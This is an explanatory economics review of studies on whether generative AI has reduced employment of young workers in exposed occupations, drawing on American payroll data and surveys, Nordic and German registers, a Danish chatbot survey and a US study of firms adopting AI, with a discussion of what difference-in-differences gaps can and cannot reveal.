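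A general hiring freeze could also reduce young people's employment more in exposed jobs than in others, even if AI had no effect. Suppose an accounts office and a warehouse each employ 40 people aged 22 to 25, and ten in each turn 26 every year. The office requires a degree, so it has no 21-year-olds and must hire ten people a year to keep the group at 40. The warehouse already employs ten 21-year-olds who will turn 22. If both stop hiring for a year and nobody leaves, the office's group shrinks to 30 while the warehouse's stays at 40.

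This mechanism depends on degrees, so it should be weak in occupations that don't require them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in those occupations and among 18- to 21-year-olds. The freeze therefore probably contributed to the decline but is unlikely to explain all of it.

### How much of the gap is about education?

Exposed occupations employ far more graduates, and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a graduate share above 35 per cent. The exposure score may therefore reflect anything that has hurt recent graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic.

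When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap falls from 18 to 9 percentage points (standard error 5). In their other sample, of firms observed since 2021, it falls from 19 to 6 points, and they can no longer distinguish it from zero. No other control they try weakens the result as much.

The researchers argue that controlling for education may remove part of the effect of AI, because language models are best at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. They therefore treat the estimates with and without the control as the two ends of a range. In occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, the most exposed jobs still shrank for young people while the least exposed grew, so education cannot explain the whole difference. In occupations made up mostly of graduates, young people's employment fell overall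 and exposure made less difference. Half the gap could therefore come either from AI or from a poor market for graduates, and the payroll data are not enough to tell which.

### Are ADP's clients typical?

The ADP payroll sample overrepresents large firms, manufacturing and exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, young people's employment growth between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, compared with 13.2 points lower in the ADP data. Sampling error alone could explain the 2.2-point gap.

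Brynjolfsson and colleagues find similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 points in the ADP payroll records and 21 in the survey. The sources differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people gaining in exposed jobs. Part of this difference comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents. Without the weights, the survey's overall gap grows to 4.7 points, still well below the payroll figure. Some of the remaining difference may come from young people finding exposed jobs at firms outside the ADP sample.

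Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use the monthly Current Population Survey to compare employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed and other occupations, then subtract the same comparison for people aged 30 to 49. They find almost no relative decline in young workers' employment in exposed occupations up to June 2025, and a decline of about 12 per cent from July 2025 to September 2026. The number of young people in exposed occupations had hardly changed since 2022, so the relative decline came from employment growth in other occupations and among older workers. The 12 per cent estimate falls to 2 per cent, and is no longer distinguishable from zero, when every combination of occupation, state and month counts equally instead of in proportion to its employment.

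The surveys support the direction of the payroll result but not its size. The 19 per cent figure probably applies to firms like ADP's clients rather than to the whole country.

### Young workers fell behind in earlier recessions too

Meng and Chen also use the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, the data source for the Census Bureau study, to apply the same classification of exposed industries to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, before generative AI existed. The table shows employment changes in 21 states from the year before each episode to its end, for young workers (aged 22 to 24) and older workers (aged 35 to 44). The changes are in log points, which are close to percentages when small.

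| | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–2009 recession and aftermath | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Relative decline of the young | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

In the recent period, employment of young workers in exposed industries fell 22.5 points relative to their employment in other industries. The gap for older workers was 4.7 points, so the relative decline was 17.8 points larger for young workers. The figures for 2001 and 2008–2009 are almost the same. Employment of young workers in these industries evidently falls more when firms cut back for other reasons, so the recent decline is weak evidence that AI caused it.

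In both recessions, however, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs. Since 2022 there has been no recession, and older workers' employment in these industries has risen slightly, though the rise is too small to distinguish from zero. Meng and Chen calculate the same figure for 30 periods outside the 2007–2009 recession, and nearly all lie between −8 and +8 points. So something unusual has happened to young workers since 2022, whether or not AI caused it.

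A further test shuffles the exposure labels at random to check whether exposure distinguishes the losing industries. A gap as large as the observed one almost never appears when any industry can receive any label, but it appears 12 per cent of the time when labels move only between industries in the same broad sector. The evidence is therefore considerably weaker within sectors than across the whole economy.

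Their work also complicates the finding that hiring explains the decline, because the split between hiring and departures depends on how they are counted. If a firm hires ten people in January and three of them leave in February, statisticians can record ten hires and three departures, or only the seven hires still there at the end of March. Employment rises by seven either way. When every hire and departure is counted, departures contribute 19 points to the young workers' relative decline and hires only 5, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. When only hires who remain at the end of the quarter are counted, hiring contributes 15 points and departures 9. Other changes, such as people ageing out of the group, offset some of the total.

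### Sweden

European registers cover all employees, not only those of ADP's clients, and they record occupations. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) uses the monthly reports that every Swedish employer files with the tax authority. It divides occupations into quartiles using its own exposure index, which is based on AI systems' scores on benchmark tests, and compares these quartiles within the same employer and month. This removes shocks that affect all of an employer's jobs alike.

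By the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the quarter of occupations most exposed to generative AI had fallen by 5.5 per cent relative to less exposed jobs at the same employers. The fall was 4.9 per cent for ages 26 to 30, while employment of people over 50 rose by 1.3 per cent. Most of the decline came after the start of 2024, and the average decline since ChatGPT's release is only 1 per cent. This gradual decline fits the spread of a new technology better than the sudden fall in American hiring in late 2022 does.

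The Swedish groups also followed different employment trends before ChatGPT, which weakens the design. But young people's employment had been growing slightly faster in exposed jobs than in others, so if that trend had continued, it would have produced a gain. In a test that sets ChatGPT's release at July 2022, the estimates stay flat through 2023 and fall only later.

In a later article for the magazine ProMarket, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues report that the adjustment came mainly through hiring, while the change in departures was about a quarter as large. Swedish law generally requires firms to dismiss the most recently hired first, which makes it costly to choose whom to lay off and may lead firms to hire less. This rule also means that a firm in trouble tends to lose its youngest workers for reasons unrelated to AI.

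Job advertisements suggest a larger role for interest rates. The Swedish central bank first raised its rate in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Advertisements for the most exposed occupations fell by about 12 per cent relative to others after the rate rise. They fell by a further 6 per cent after ChatGPT, but that decline is not statistically distinguishable from zero. When exposure is measured with the score by Eloundou and colleagues, however, more of the decline comes after ChatGPT. Lodefalk and colleagues suggest that employers advertise about as many posts as before but fill fewer of them with juniors, which vacancy data would miss.

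### Finland, Norway and Germany

Kauhanen and Rouvinen repeated the American analysis with data up to September 2025 from Finland's incomes register, which covers about 1.3 million private-sector employees a month. Employment of Finns aged 26 to 30 declined slightly, but by a similar amount in occupations with high and low exposure. Pay showed no lasting difference either. In a within-firm comparison like the Swedish one, employment of young workers in exposed jobs, if anything, rose slightly. The result is the same with Anthropic's index, including its measure of automation. The within-firm comparison only includes firms with at least ten employees in the age group every month, so it leaves out many small employers.

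In *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Facius and Iacono use Norwegian registers from 2015 to March 2025 and three research designs, and find no robust loss of jobs among young workers in exposed occupations. In Norwegian SciTech News' *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* (2026), they describe a slight negative tendency that is too small to distinguish from zero. Hernæs and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, cover all private-sector jobs in Norway up to February 2026. They find that employment has grown by 0.1 per cent in the most exposed occupations since October 2022 and by 0.3 per cent in the least exposed. Their estimate for young workers is close to zero but imprecise.

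The only account for Germany is indirect. In January 2026 the government answered a Green Party question about the prospects of people starting their careers, published by the Bundestag as *Berufseinstieg vor dem Hintergrund von künstlicher Intelligenz und konjunktureller Schwäche* (2026). According to heise online's *Federal Government*, a news report on the answer, the labour ministry cited IAB studies, similar to the American ones, that found no significant decline among young employees. The ministry blamed the stagnant economy for the shortage of openings, particularly in business services, trade and IT. The news report gives no estimates, so "no significant decline" could mean that the effect is close to zero or that the data were too noisy to detect one.

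Other evidence is mixed. Meng and Chen cite French research in which employers hired fewer young people on permanent contracts in exposed jobs but also ended fewer of those contracts. Danish registers show a decline in exposed occupations, but Humlum and Vestergaard do not find that workplaces using chatbots drive it.

### Why might countries differ?

Differences in method do not seem to explain the contrast between Sweden and Finland. When Lodefalk and colleagues reweighted their Swedish data to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations and switched to the exposure score used in Finland, the estimated decline in Sweden barely changed.

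Differences in AI use are not an obvious explanation either. In 2025, 37 per cent of employed Finns and 35 per cent of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work. Norwegian SciTech News described the Norwegian share as the highest in Europe, though surveys define use differently. An American survey cited by Kauhanen and Rouvinen put the US share at 46 per cent in mid-2025 and 36 per cent in December.

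Finns also tend to start work later, so many who will enter exposed professions may not yet have done so at ages 22 to 25. Kauhanen and Rouvinen therefore also look at ages up to 30, and find no gap there.

Vocational training could explain some of the difference. Lodefalk and colleagues suggest that it may steer young Finns into less exposed jobs. In Germany, many young people enter work through an apprenticeship, and a firm that has paid to train a clerk for three years has a reason to keep her that an American employer choosing among new graduates lacks. German firms kept a record 79 per cent of their apprentices in 2024, even though the economy was stagnant.

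## Have workers and workplaces that adopted AI chatbots fared differently?

By the end of 2024, Danish workers who used chatbots had seen no change in pay or hours relative to similar workers who did not. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not cut jobs relative to other workplaces either. Humlum and Vestergaard could make these comparisons because they asked people whether they used chatbots. An exposure score would not distinguish an accounts office that bans chatbots from one that relies on them. However, a study of American firms, based on job advertisements and online CVs, finds that junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI.

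### The Danish survey

In late 2024, Statistics Denmark sent survey invitations to 115,000 people through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. They worked in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. The economists drew workplaces at random and invited nearly everyone there who worked in the chosen occupation. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces, 22 per cent of those invited, gave complete answers.

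A response rate this low would be a problem if people who like AI were more likely to reply. To check for this, the economists randomly varied the prize that respondents could win, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes brought in slightly more people, who used chatbots about as much as the other respondents.

Among respondents, 43 per cent said their employer encouraged chatbots, 21 per cent said it allowed them and 6 per cent said it prohibited them. Where the employer had taken no initiative, 41 per cent had used a chatbot for work and 7 per cent did so daily. Where the employer encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and offered training, 93 per cent had used one and 28 per cent did so daily. Users' estimates imply that they saved about 3 per cent of their working hours on average.

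Employers that encourage chatbot use look much like those that don't, which makes comparisons between them more credible. Within an occupation, a firm's age, size, productivity and ownership explain only 1.3 per cent of the differences in encouragement.

### No change in pay or hours

Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 per cent more than non-users in the same occupation whose employers did not, and other users earned about 4 per cent more. These gaps already existed before ChatGPT's release. The economists therefore use an event study, which compares how much users' and non-users' pay has changed in each month since November 2022, among people of similar age, experience and occupation.

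The difference stays close to zero after ChatGPT's release, as it does for hourly pay, hours worked and the chance of being in work. This also holds for people who use chatbots every day, those who say they save more than an hour a day, and those who had started using them by 2023. Software developers, who mostly negotiate their own pay, did no better than teachers, whose pay comes from central agreements, though estimates for single occupations are imprecise.

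Humlum and Vestergaard say they can rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. That figure comes from an estimate that combines the months of each year and subtracts a straight-line trend for chatbot users, whose pay was already growing slightly faster than non-users'. The subtraction also removes part of any effect that builds up slowly. An effect that grew steadily from zero to 3 per cent by December 2024 would appear as only about 1.5 per cent for 2024. The month-by-month estimates do not subtract a trend and rule out effects larger than 3 per cent, which is the safer bound for a gradual change.

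The survey also reached only people who were working in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so it could not include a customer-service worker who had lost her job to a chatbot a year earlier.

Workers who save time by using chatbots earn no more, and nearly 98 per cent of users said that chatbots had not affected their pay. This is somewhat surprising, because in a competitive labour market an employer should have to pay for a skill that workers acquired on their own and could take elsewhere. Users may overestimate the time they save, or they may accept the same pay because the work has become easier or more interesting. Employers may also be getting more work for the same wage, since 85 per cent of users who save time spend some of it on other tasks.

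### More changes of occupation

Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users. To measure this, the economists take each person's occupation in December 2024 and count the hours the person worked in it in every earlier month. Someone who moved from sales to IT support in 2023, for example, has no hours in IT support before the move. By December 2024, users' hours in their latest occupation had risen more than non-users' hours, and the difference was about 4 per cent of a full-time job. An extra 4 switchers in every 100 users would produce roughly that difference.

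The extra moves were mainly into IT support and, to some extent, clerical work. There was no such pattern among teachers and accountants, who need years of formal education. Humlum and Vestergaard think chatbots may help newcomers by giving them expertise they lack, but acknowledge that people who have just changed jobs may simply find chatbots more useful.

The absence of a gap before ChatGPT suggests that chatbot users were not always more mobile, but it does not show whether the switch or the chatbot use came first. If people who switched in 2023 or 2024 took up chatbots because they were new to the work, the gap would also open only after 2022.

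Earnings of chatbot users who switched occupations grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers between November 2022 and December 2024. But the comparison group is everyone employed in both months, most of whom presumably stayed in the same occupation. People often change occupations for better pay, so a comparison with non-users who also switched would be more informative.

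### New tasks

Chatbots have also created new work, which fits the reinstatement effect in the task model. About 8 per cent of users at workplaces without any initiative reported entirely new tasks, compared with about 17 per cent at workplaces with one. Of the new tasks that involve AI, about 42 per cent consist of producing content, such as drafting marketing copy; 35 per cent of checking AI output and compliance; and 26 per cent of fitting the tools into existing work.

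Some of this work falls on people who have never used a chatbot. Among teachers in that group, one in ten reported extra work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to pupils' use of it. This may be new demand for labour, but it has not added to recorded hours. Teachers may be working longer than the register shows, for example by checking essays in the evening.

### Young workers at workplaces that encourage chatbots

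Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen in several of the exposed occupations in Denmark, including software development, law and marketing. To check whether the fall occurred at the workplaces that took up chatbots, the economists compare workplaces that encourage chatbots with those that do not, before and after November 2022. The registers they use cover all staff, not just the survey respondents.

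Total employment changed by about the same amount in both groups, and the economists rule out a difference of more than 2 per cent. They also find no difference in hiring and departures, or in the hours of people employed at these workplaces before ChatGPT, including those who later moved elsewhere. The share of young workers also changed similarly in both groups, and the economists rule out a gap of more than a third of a percentage point.

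This limits how much of the decline could have been caused by workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Young people's share of employment in these occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8 per cent. If 43 per cent of workplaces encouraged chatbots and young people's share fell by the full third of a point in each, the overall share would fall by 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), less than a quarter of the decline.

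The calculation assumes that chatbots had no effect at workplaces that did not encourage their use, although many people there use them too. Encouragement raises the share of staff who have used a chatbot from about 41 to 76 per cent, so the Danish comparison is between workplaces with more chatbot use and workplaces with less.

### American firms that recruit AI integrators

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised at least one job that involves building generative AI into the firm's own work. They searched 199 million American job advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", then used a language model to pick out the ones for such jobs. By March 2025, 10,433 of the 281,111 firms in the data (3.7 per cent) were adopters by this measure, and they accounted for 16 per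 cent of the jobs.

The employment data come from LinkedIn profiles collected by Revelio Labs, a data company that also grades every job by seniority. From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms. Six quarters after the start of 2023, it was about 9 per cent lower at adopters, while senior employment kept growing faster there, as it had for years. The 9 per cent gap between juniors and seniors remains when the economists compare the two groups within the same firm and quarter, which removes anything that affects the whole firm equally.

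The fall in junior employment came from hiring. Adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter than they otherwise would have, which Hosseini and Lichtinger describe as a fall of about 80 per cent. But they divide by the average for all firms, 5.1 junior hires a quarter, and adopters are about five times as large as other firms. An adopter hires about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so the fall is closer to 27 per cent. Junior departures also fell, by 1.1 a quarter, so the net loss was 2.9 juniors a quarter, or about 26 over nine quarters. That is about 12 per cent of the average adopter's 226 or so juniors, which is close to the main estimate. An 80 per cent fall in adopters' junior hiring would have produced a far larger loss.

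### Why would firms hire fewer juniors?

In experiments, chatbots usually help inexperienced workers most, but the task model explains how they could still reduce demand for juniors. Juniors tend to do the simplest tasks, which AI may take over completely. Each junior also gets more done on the remaining tasks, so a firm that needs a fairly fixed mix of tasks needs fewer juniors. They gain only if AI enables them to take over work from seniors.

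Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for changes in the tasks listed in 355,013 job advertisements from 1,000 firms. Within the same firm and occupation, tasks that AI can do disappeared from junior advertisements faster at firms that had adopted AI than at other firms. The gap between the least and most exposed tasks was around 15 percentage points, though the estimate is only marginally distinguishable from zero. They found no such change in senior advertisements, and no sign that tasks usually done by senior workers had moved into junior jobs.

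Wang and colleagues, who also use American job advertisements, do find that firms moved senior hiring away from work exposed to AI, before they did the same for junior hiring. For junior jobs, firms both shifted hiring in this way and rewrote the tasks.

### Did AI cause the American decline?

Adopters differ from other firms much more in the American data than in the Danish data. More than half of the American adopters are in information or professional services, compared with about a fifth of other firms. Technology firms hired heavily after the pandemic and then cut back, and many of them would also be recruiting AI specialists. Adopters may also be more likely to let people work from home, which could make it harder to train juniors.

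The economists address some of this. They give each broad industry its own baseline for juniors and seniors in every quarter, and the result hardly changes. They also find that adopters' employment had not fallen more than other firms' after unexpected interest-rate rises between 2015 and 2021. But the industry baselines don't account for differences within an industry, and "information" covers newspapers as well as software companies. A small response to earlier rate changes may also be a poor guide to the steep increases of 2022 and 2023.

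The detailed results for juniors are consistent with a hiring boom that reversed. Between 2018 and the release of ChatGPT, adopters expanded junior employment in highly exposed occupations by 14 log points more than in less exposed ones, relative to other firms. They then lost half of that gain. Senior employment in the same occupations kept growing, so a general correction in technology jobs cannot fully explain the junior decline.

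Another problem is that junior employment at the adopters starts to fall in early 2023, before most of them had advertised for their first integrator. Only about 30 firms a month placed such an advertisement before then, so only about 500 of the 10,433 adopters could have done so by the end of 2022. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon.

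Their other test lines up firms by the date of their first integrator advertisement. Junior employment is flat for the eight quarters before the advertisement, starts falling about two quarters after it, and is 8 per cent lower after eight quarters. This supports the idea that adoption matters. It does not fit well with firms cutting hiring in anticipation, because the fall should then have begun before the advertisement.

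### Different meanings of adoption

| | Denmark: Humlum and Vestergaard | United States: Hosseini and Lichtinger |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting employer | staff say it encourages chatbots | has advertised for someone to integrate generative AI |
| How common | 43 per cent of surveyed workers | 3.7 per cent of firms, 16 per cent of jobs |
| Group at risk | ages 22 to 25 | entry-level and junior posts |
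| Employment data | tax records | LinkedIn profiles |
| Data end | December 2024 | March 2025 |
| Result | no difference in the share of young workers | junior employment about 9 per cent lower |

Both results could be right. A firm that pays a specialist to rebuild its customer service around a language model has probably gone much further than one that tells its staff they may use ChatGPT. The Danish group includes both kinds of employer, so the light users may hide any effect among the heavy users. But employment did not differ even at the Danish workplaces that also supplied a chatbot and trained their staff.

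The American method misses firms that use AI without advertising for a specialist. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this "silent" adoption and note that it puts some users in the comparison group, which would tend to make the estimated fall too small. The method also counts as adopters some consultancies that integrate AI for their clients. The Danish survey relies on workers' reports of their employer's policy, although colleagues mostly agree, and it does not record when the policy began.

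The Danish study has the better comparison group, but firms in the American study differ more in how they use AI. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) cite research that, in contrast to the American result, finds a positive association between firms' adoption of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and entry-level hiring.

### What non-adopters can hide

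Comparisons like these measure the difference between adopters and non-adopters. As in the warehouse example, that difference exaggerates the total change if workers move from one group to the other. It understates the total change if both groups cut jobs because they expect AI to do more of the work. Suppose two accounts offices each employ 100 people and only one adopts chatbots. If each office lets ten posts lapse in anticipation, the comparison shows no effect, though 20 jobs have gone.

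Humlum and Vestergaard argue that effects on non-adopters have been small. In their model, adopters affect other employers only by growing, shrinking or changing what they pay, and adopters did none of these. The 11 occupations' share of all hours worked in Denmark also stayed steady at 20 per cent, and 99.5 per cent of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their pay.

The model does not cover firms that cut hiring in anticipation of AI, which the economists name as a possible cause of the decline among young workers. It also leaves out the effect of customers adopting chatbots. If companies start translating their own letters with a chatbot, translation agencies lose work whether or not their own staff use AI. The steady share of hours is better evidence against a large general loss, but it could have stayed steady while openings for young people fell, because they hold only about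 8 per cent of these jobs.

The loss in the American data may look larger than it is, because juniors whom adopters turn away may find work at other firms. Even if none do, the national effect would be modest. Adopters employ roughly one in eight juniors in the sample, so a 9 per cent fall there amounts to a little over 1 per cent of all junior jobs. Like the Danish calculation, this suggests that identifiable adopters cannot account for most of the decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations. Either AI reduced employment at firms that neither study counts as adopters, or something else caused much of the decline.

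### How small an effect could the Danish data detect?

A finding of no effect is informative only if the study could have found one. Economists summarise this with the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study would have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing from zero:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × standard error

standard error = spread of outcomes × √(1/number of users + 1/number of non-users)

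The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84, the extra margin needed for an 80 per cent chance of passing it.

In the Danish survey, 14,790 respondents had used chatbots for work and 10,006 had not. The standard deviation of unexplained pay changes by December 2024 was about 0.285 in logs. Group sizes this large multiply that by 0.0129, giving a standard error of 0.0037 for the difference between users and non-users, so the smallest effect the comparison could reliably detect is about 1 per cent. The true minimum is higher, because the study compares users only with non-users whose employers do not encourage chatbots, and because colleagues' pay tends to move together.

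The study would have detected a pay rise of 3 per cent, matching the share of hours that users say they save, but pay seldom rises as much as productivity. Hoeck's estimates for Denmark imply that a 3 per cent productivity gain would raise pay by only 0.15 to 0.27 per cent. Detecting so small a rise would take about 15 to 47 times as many respondents, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The survey can therefore rule out a large pay gain from chatbots, but not one of the usual size.

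### Could all the time saved have become lost jobs?

Meng and Chen ask a similar question about employment in the United States. Several American studies find no clear decline in exposed occupations, and the two economists calculate how large a loss those results leave possible. They assume that

change in log employment = −q × share of work time done with AI

where q is the loss of employment per unit of AI time. To judge how large q could be, they compare it with the case in which employers turn every hour saved into fewer jobs. American workers report saving about 0.36 hours for each hour they use AI, so in that case q is 0.36. An occupation that does 10 per cent of its work with AI would save 3.6 per cent of its hours and lose about 3.6 per cent of its jobs.

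They then use the Current Population Survey to re-estimate a comparison between more and less exposed occupations devised by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University. By early 2026, employment in the more exposed occupations had grown by about 1.3 per cent relative to the others, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 5.0 per cent to a rise of 7.6 per cent. The lower end corresponds to a q of 0.39. Since this is above 0.36, the data are compatible with all the time saved having become lost jobs, but also with no loss or a gain.

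When the economists remove the 2015–2019 trend, the upper bound is 0.38, still just above the benchmark. An earlier calculation with 499 random resamplings of the data had put the upper bound below the benchmark, but it moved above when they used about two million. A second comparison, based on work by Bharat Chandar, gives an upper bound of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

The result depends on several assumptions:

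- Each hour of AI use has the same effect on employment in every occupation.
- Time spent with AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score, which here reflects how people use Claude.
- Nothing else since 2022 has affected exposed occupations differently, and displaced workers do not move into the comparison group.
- The people who report their AI use are comparable to those in the employment survey, and the time they say they save is accurate.

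Meng and Chen's most doubtful assumption is that time spent using AI rises in proportion to exposure. If it rose about 10 per cent more steeply, the data would rule out full conversion. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, it rises much less steeply than they assume, which would mean that the data rule out even less. They caution that these groups cannot show how AI time varies between individual occupations. They also chose many details of the calculation after seeing the results.

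### Why the Danish figure is different

Meng and Chen also convert the Danish result for young workers and get a ratio of 0.34 to 0.36. This looks like the American benchmark, but it is on a different scale. The American q measures job losses per hour of AI use, so full conversion is 0.36. The Danish ratio measures job losses per hour saved, so full conversion is 1. The calculation is as follows:

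1. Suppose the share of young workers falls from 8 to 7.67 per cent, the largest fall the Danish data allow, and nobody else loses a job. The workplace has then lost 0.36 per cent of its jobs.
2. Encouragement raises the share of staff who use chatbots by 35 percentage points. If the extra users save 3 per cent of their hours, the workplace saves 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 per cent.
3. The ratio is 0.36 ÷ 1.05 = 0.34. It is 0.36 if users save 2.8 per cent, as an earlier version of the Danish study estimated.

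On these assumptions, at most about a third of the time saved turned into job losses among young people. This result seems stronger than the American one, but it assumes that every lost job belonged to someone aged 22 to 25. If workplaces cut jobs proportionally across all age groups, the share of young workers would stay at 8 per cent however many jobs disappeared.

The only check would then be total employment, where the Danish study rules out a relative fall of more than 2 per cent. If employers turned all the extra time saved into job cuts, employment would fall by about 1 per cent, a drop the study could easily have been too imprecise to detect. A larger sample would narrow these ranges, but Meng and Chen argue that researchers also need to measure how many hours each occupation spends using AI. Without that figure, researchers cannot easily say how large a fall in employment to expect.

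## Can these estimates predict the effects of future automation?

Forecasts about automation are much harder to check than forecasts about a minimum wage, because automation arrives gradually. Germany's national minimum wage of €8.50 an hour took effect on a single date, 1 January 2015, so it is a useful case for judging how far to trust elasticities. In 2014, Knabe, Schöb and Thum simulated its effect with conventional wage elasticities of labour demand and predicted a loss of almost 1 million jobs. Later evaluations found only modest losses.

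### Why the minimum-wage forecast missed

Bossler and Popp repeat the exercise with their own estimates, in which the minimum wage raised average pay by 0.7 per cent for full-time workers and 3.3 per cent for part-time workers. They multiply these increases by the elasticity of employment with respect to wages, using first the elasticity for a single firm and then the one for the whole economy. The economy-wide elasticity is smaller because recruiting gets easier when many firms cut back together. It is the right one for a policy that raises pay in every region and industry.

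| | Pay rise, per cent | One-firm elasticity | Fall in jobs, per cent | Economy-wide elasticity | Fall in jobs, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 0.7 | −0.71 | 0.50 | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Part-time | 3.3 | −0.067 | 0.22 | −0.046 | 0.15 |
| Jobs lost | | | 126,299 | | 87,844 |

The resulting estimate of about 88,000 jobs is of the same order of magnitude as the later evaluations. But the economy-wide correction removes only 38,000 jobs, so the much larger drop, from almost 1 million to 126,000, must have another cause.

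The full-time elasticity cannot be that source, because Bossler and Popp's −0.71 is larger in magnitude than the average of −0.55 in a review of 151 studies that they cite. The other two inputs, the pay rise and the tiny response of part-time jobs, are better candidates. Bossler and Popp measured the pay rise after the event, whereas a forecaster in 2014 would have had to guess it. If part-time jobs responded as strongly as full-time jobs, a 3.3 per cent pay rise would cut them by 2.4 per cent instead of 0.2. The part-time estimate is uncertain because its standard error (0.060) is almost as large as the estimate itself, and Bossler and Popp concede that errors in measuring hourly pay may have made it too small.

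The calculation also cannot show that better elasticities would have produced a good forecast in 2014, because its wage elasticity comes largely from the minimum wage, the policy whose effects it is used to predict.

The feedback correction is better supported because it rests on a separate comparison of regions. Bossler and Popp also cite a study by Dustmann and colleagues, which found that most of the jobs lost at affected firms reappeared at competing employers. That supports the mechanism, though not the exact figure. Job losses may also have been small because employers cut hours, raised prices or ignored the law, or because they had been paying workers less than they were worth to the firm and could afford the increase.

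The evaluations are also imperfect benchmarks. For example, *Long-Term Employment Effects of the Minimum Wage in Germany* (2023) divides 257 regions by how far local wages fell short of the new minimum, and compares regions above the median with those below it. All the eastern regions are in the upper group, so the comparison is partly between east and west. If the minimum wage had eliminated the same share of jobs in both groups, the comparison would show no effect.

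### A gap between groups is not a total

Almost all estimates of automation's effects have this limit because researchers compare people who are more exposed to a technology with people who are less exposed. For example, they might compare two groups of 100 workers, where automation removes five jobs from the more exposed group.

| What happens | Exposed group | Comparison group | Measured gap | All workers |
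|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five find jobs in the comparison group | 100 → 95 | 100 → 105 | about −10 per cent | 200 → 200 |
| The five find no work | 100 → 95 | 100 → 100 | −5 per cent | 200 → 195 |
| The comparison group loses five jobs too | 100 → 95 | 100 → 95 | 0 | 200 → 190 |

The measured gap is largest in the first case, where nobody ends up without a job, and disappears in the third, where the loss is greatest. Meng and Chen list the first case among the reasons why the measured decline in exposed occupations may be too large. The third could easily arise with AI, for example if researchers score occupations by what chatbots could do and a later system takes over work in occupations with low scores.

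The relationship between the gap and the total is simple:

total change = change in the comparison group + exposed group's share of workers × gap

In the first case this is 5 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. The comparison between groups gives only the gap between them. The forecaster also needs the part of the change in the comparison group that the technology caused. Statistics offices can count the total change in that group, but it has many other causes, such as population growth and interest rates.

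*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), a study of cover letters, makes the same point with a formula. A difference-in-differences estimate equals the effect of a person's own access to a tool, plus any difference between the tool's market-wide effects on people with access and on those without. If the market-wide effects are the same for both groups, the second term is zero and the estimate does not include them.

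Economists have to add a model to get from a gap to a total effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo did this for robots in the United States, and Bossler and Popp did it to calculate the feedback from labor market tightness. Both steps are reasonable, but using register data as inputs does not verify a model's assumptions.

### What happens when a forecaster extrapolates

If AI halved the number of vacancies per job seeker in Germany, the German wage elasticities imply that pay would be 0.3 to 0.8 per cent lower, or 30 to 80 cents a day for a clerk on €100 a day. Bossler and Popp, using a different instrument, also find a small response, with pay rising by almost 1 per cent when vacancies per job seeker doubled.

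The wage elasticity describes only people who still have a job, so it leaves out the earnings of those who lose theirs. In Bossler and Popp's comparison of regions, tightness falls by 9.3 per cent when full-time employment falls by 1 per cent. In reverse, a halving of tightness goes with about 7 per cent fewer full-time jobs (a halving is a fall of 0.69 in logs, and 0.69 ÷ 9.3 = 0.075). If 100 clerks together earn €10,000 a day, and seven lose their jobs while the other 93 take a pay cut of 0.8 per cent, the group's daily earnings fall to about €9,226. Lost jobs account for nine-tenths of that fall. The calculation leaves out what the seven will earn later, and the Dutch and Swedish registers show that earnings losses after losing a job can last for years.

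The employment elasticity can also mislead forecasters. Bossler and Popp's estimate for a single firm implies that employment rises by 3.5 per cent when labour market tightness halves. This figure covers the extra hiring that follows when recruiting becomes cheaper, but not the job losses that made it cheaper, which forecasters have to estimate from other sources.

Technology also changes the value of an hour of work, which the German tightness estimates exclude by design. Forecasts based on tasks therefore look very different. For the United States, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo estimate that a group's relative pay falls by 12 per cent when it loses 10 per cent of its tasks. The two estimates are compatible because the German one isolates a single channel, while the American one includes everything that automation did to a group over 36 years. But the American figure measures a gap between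 groups, which has the problem just described, so neither estimate is a forecast of average pay.

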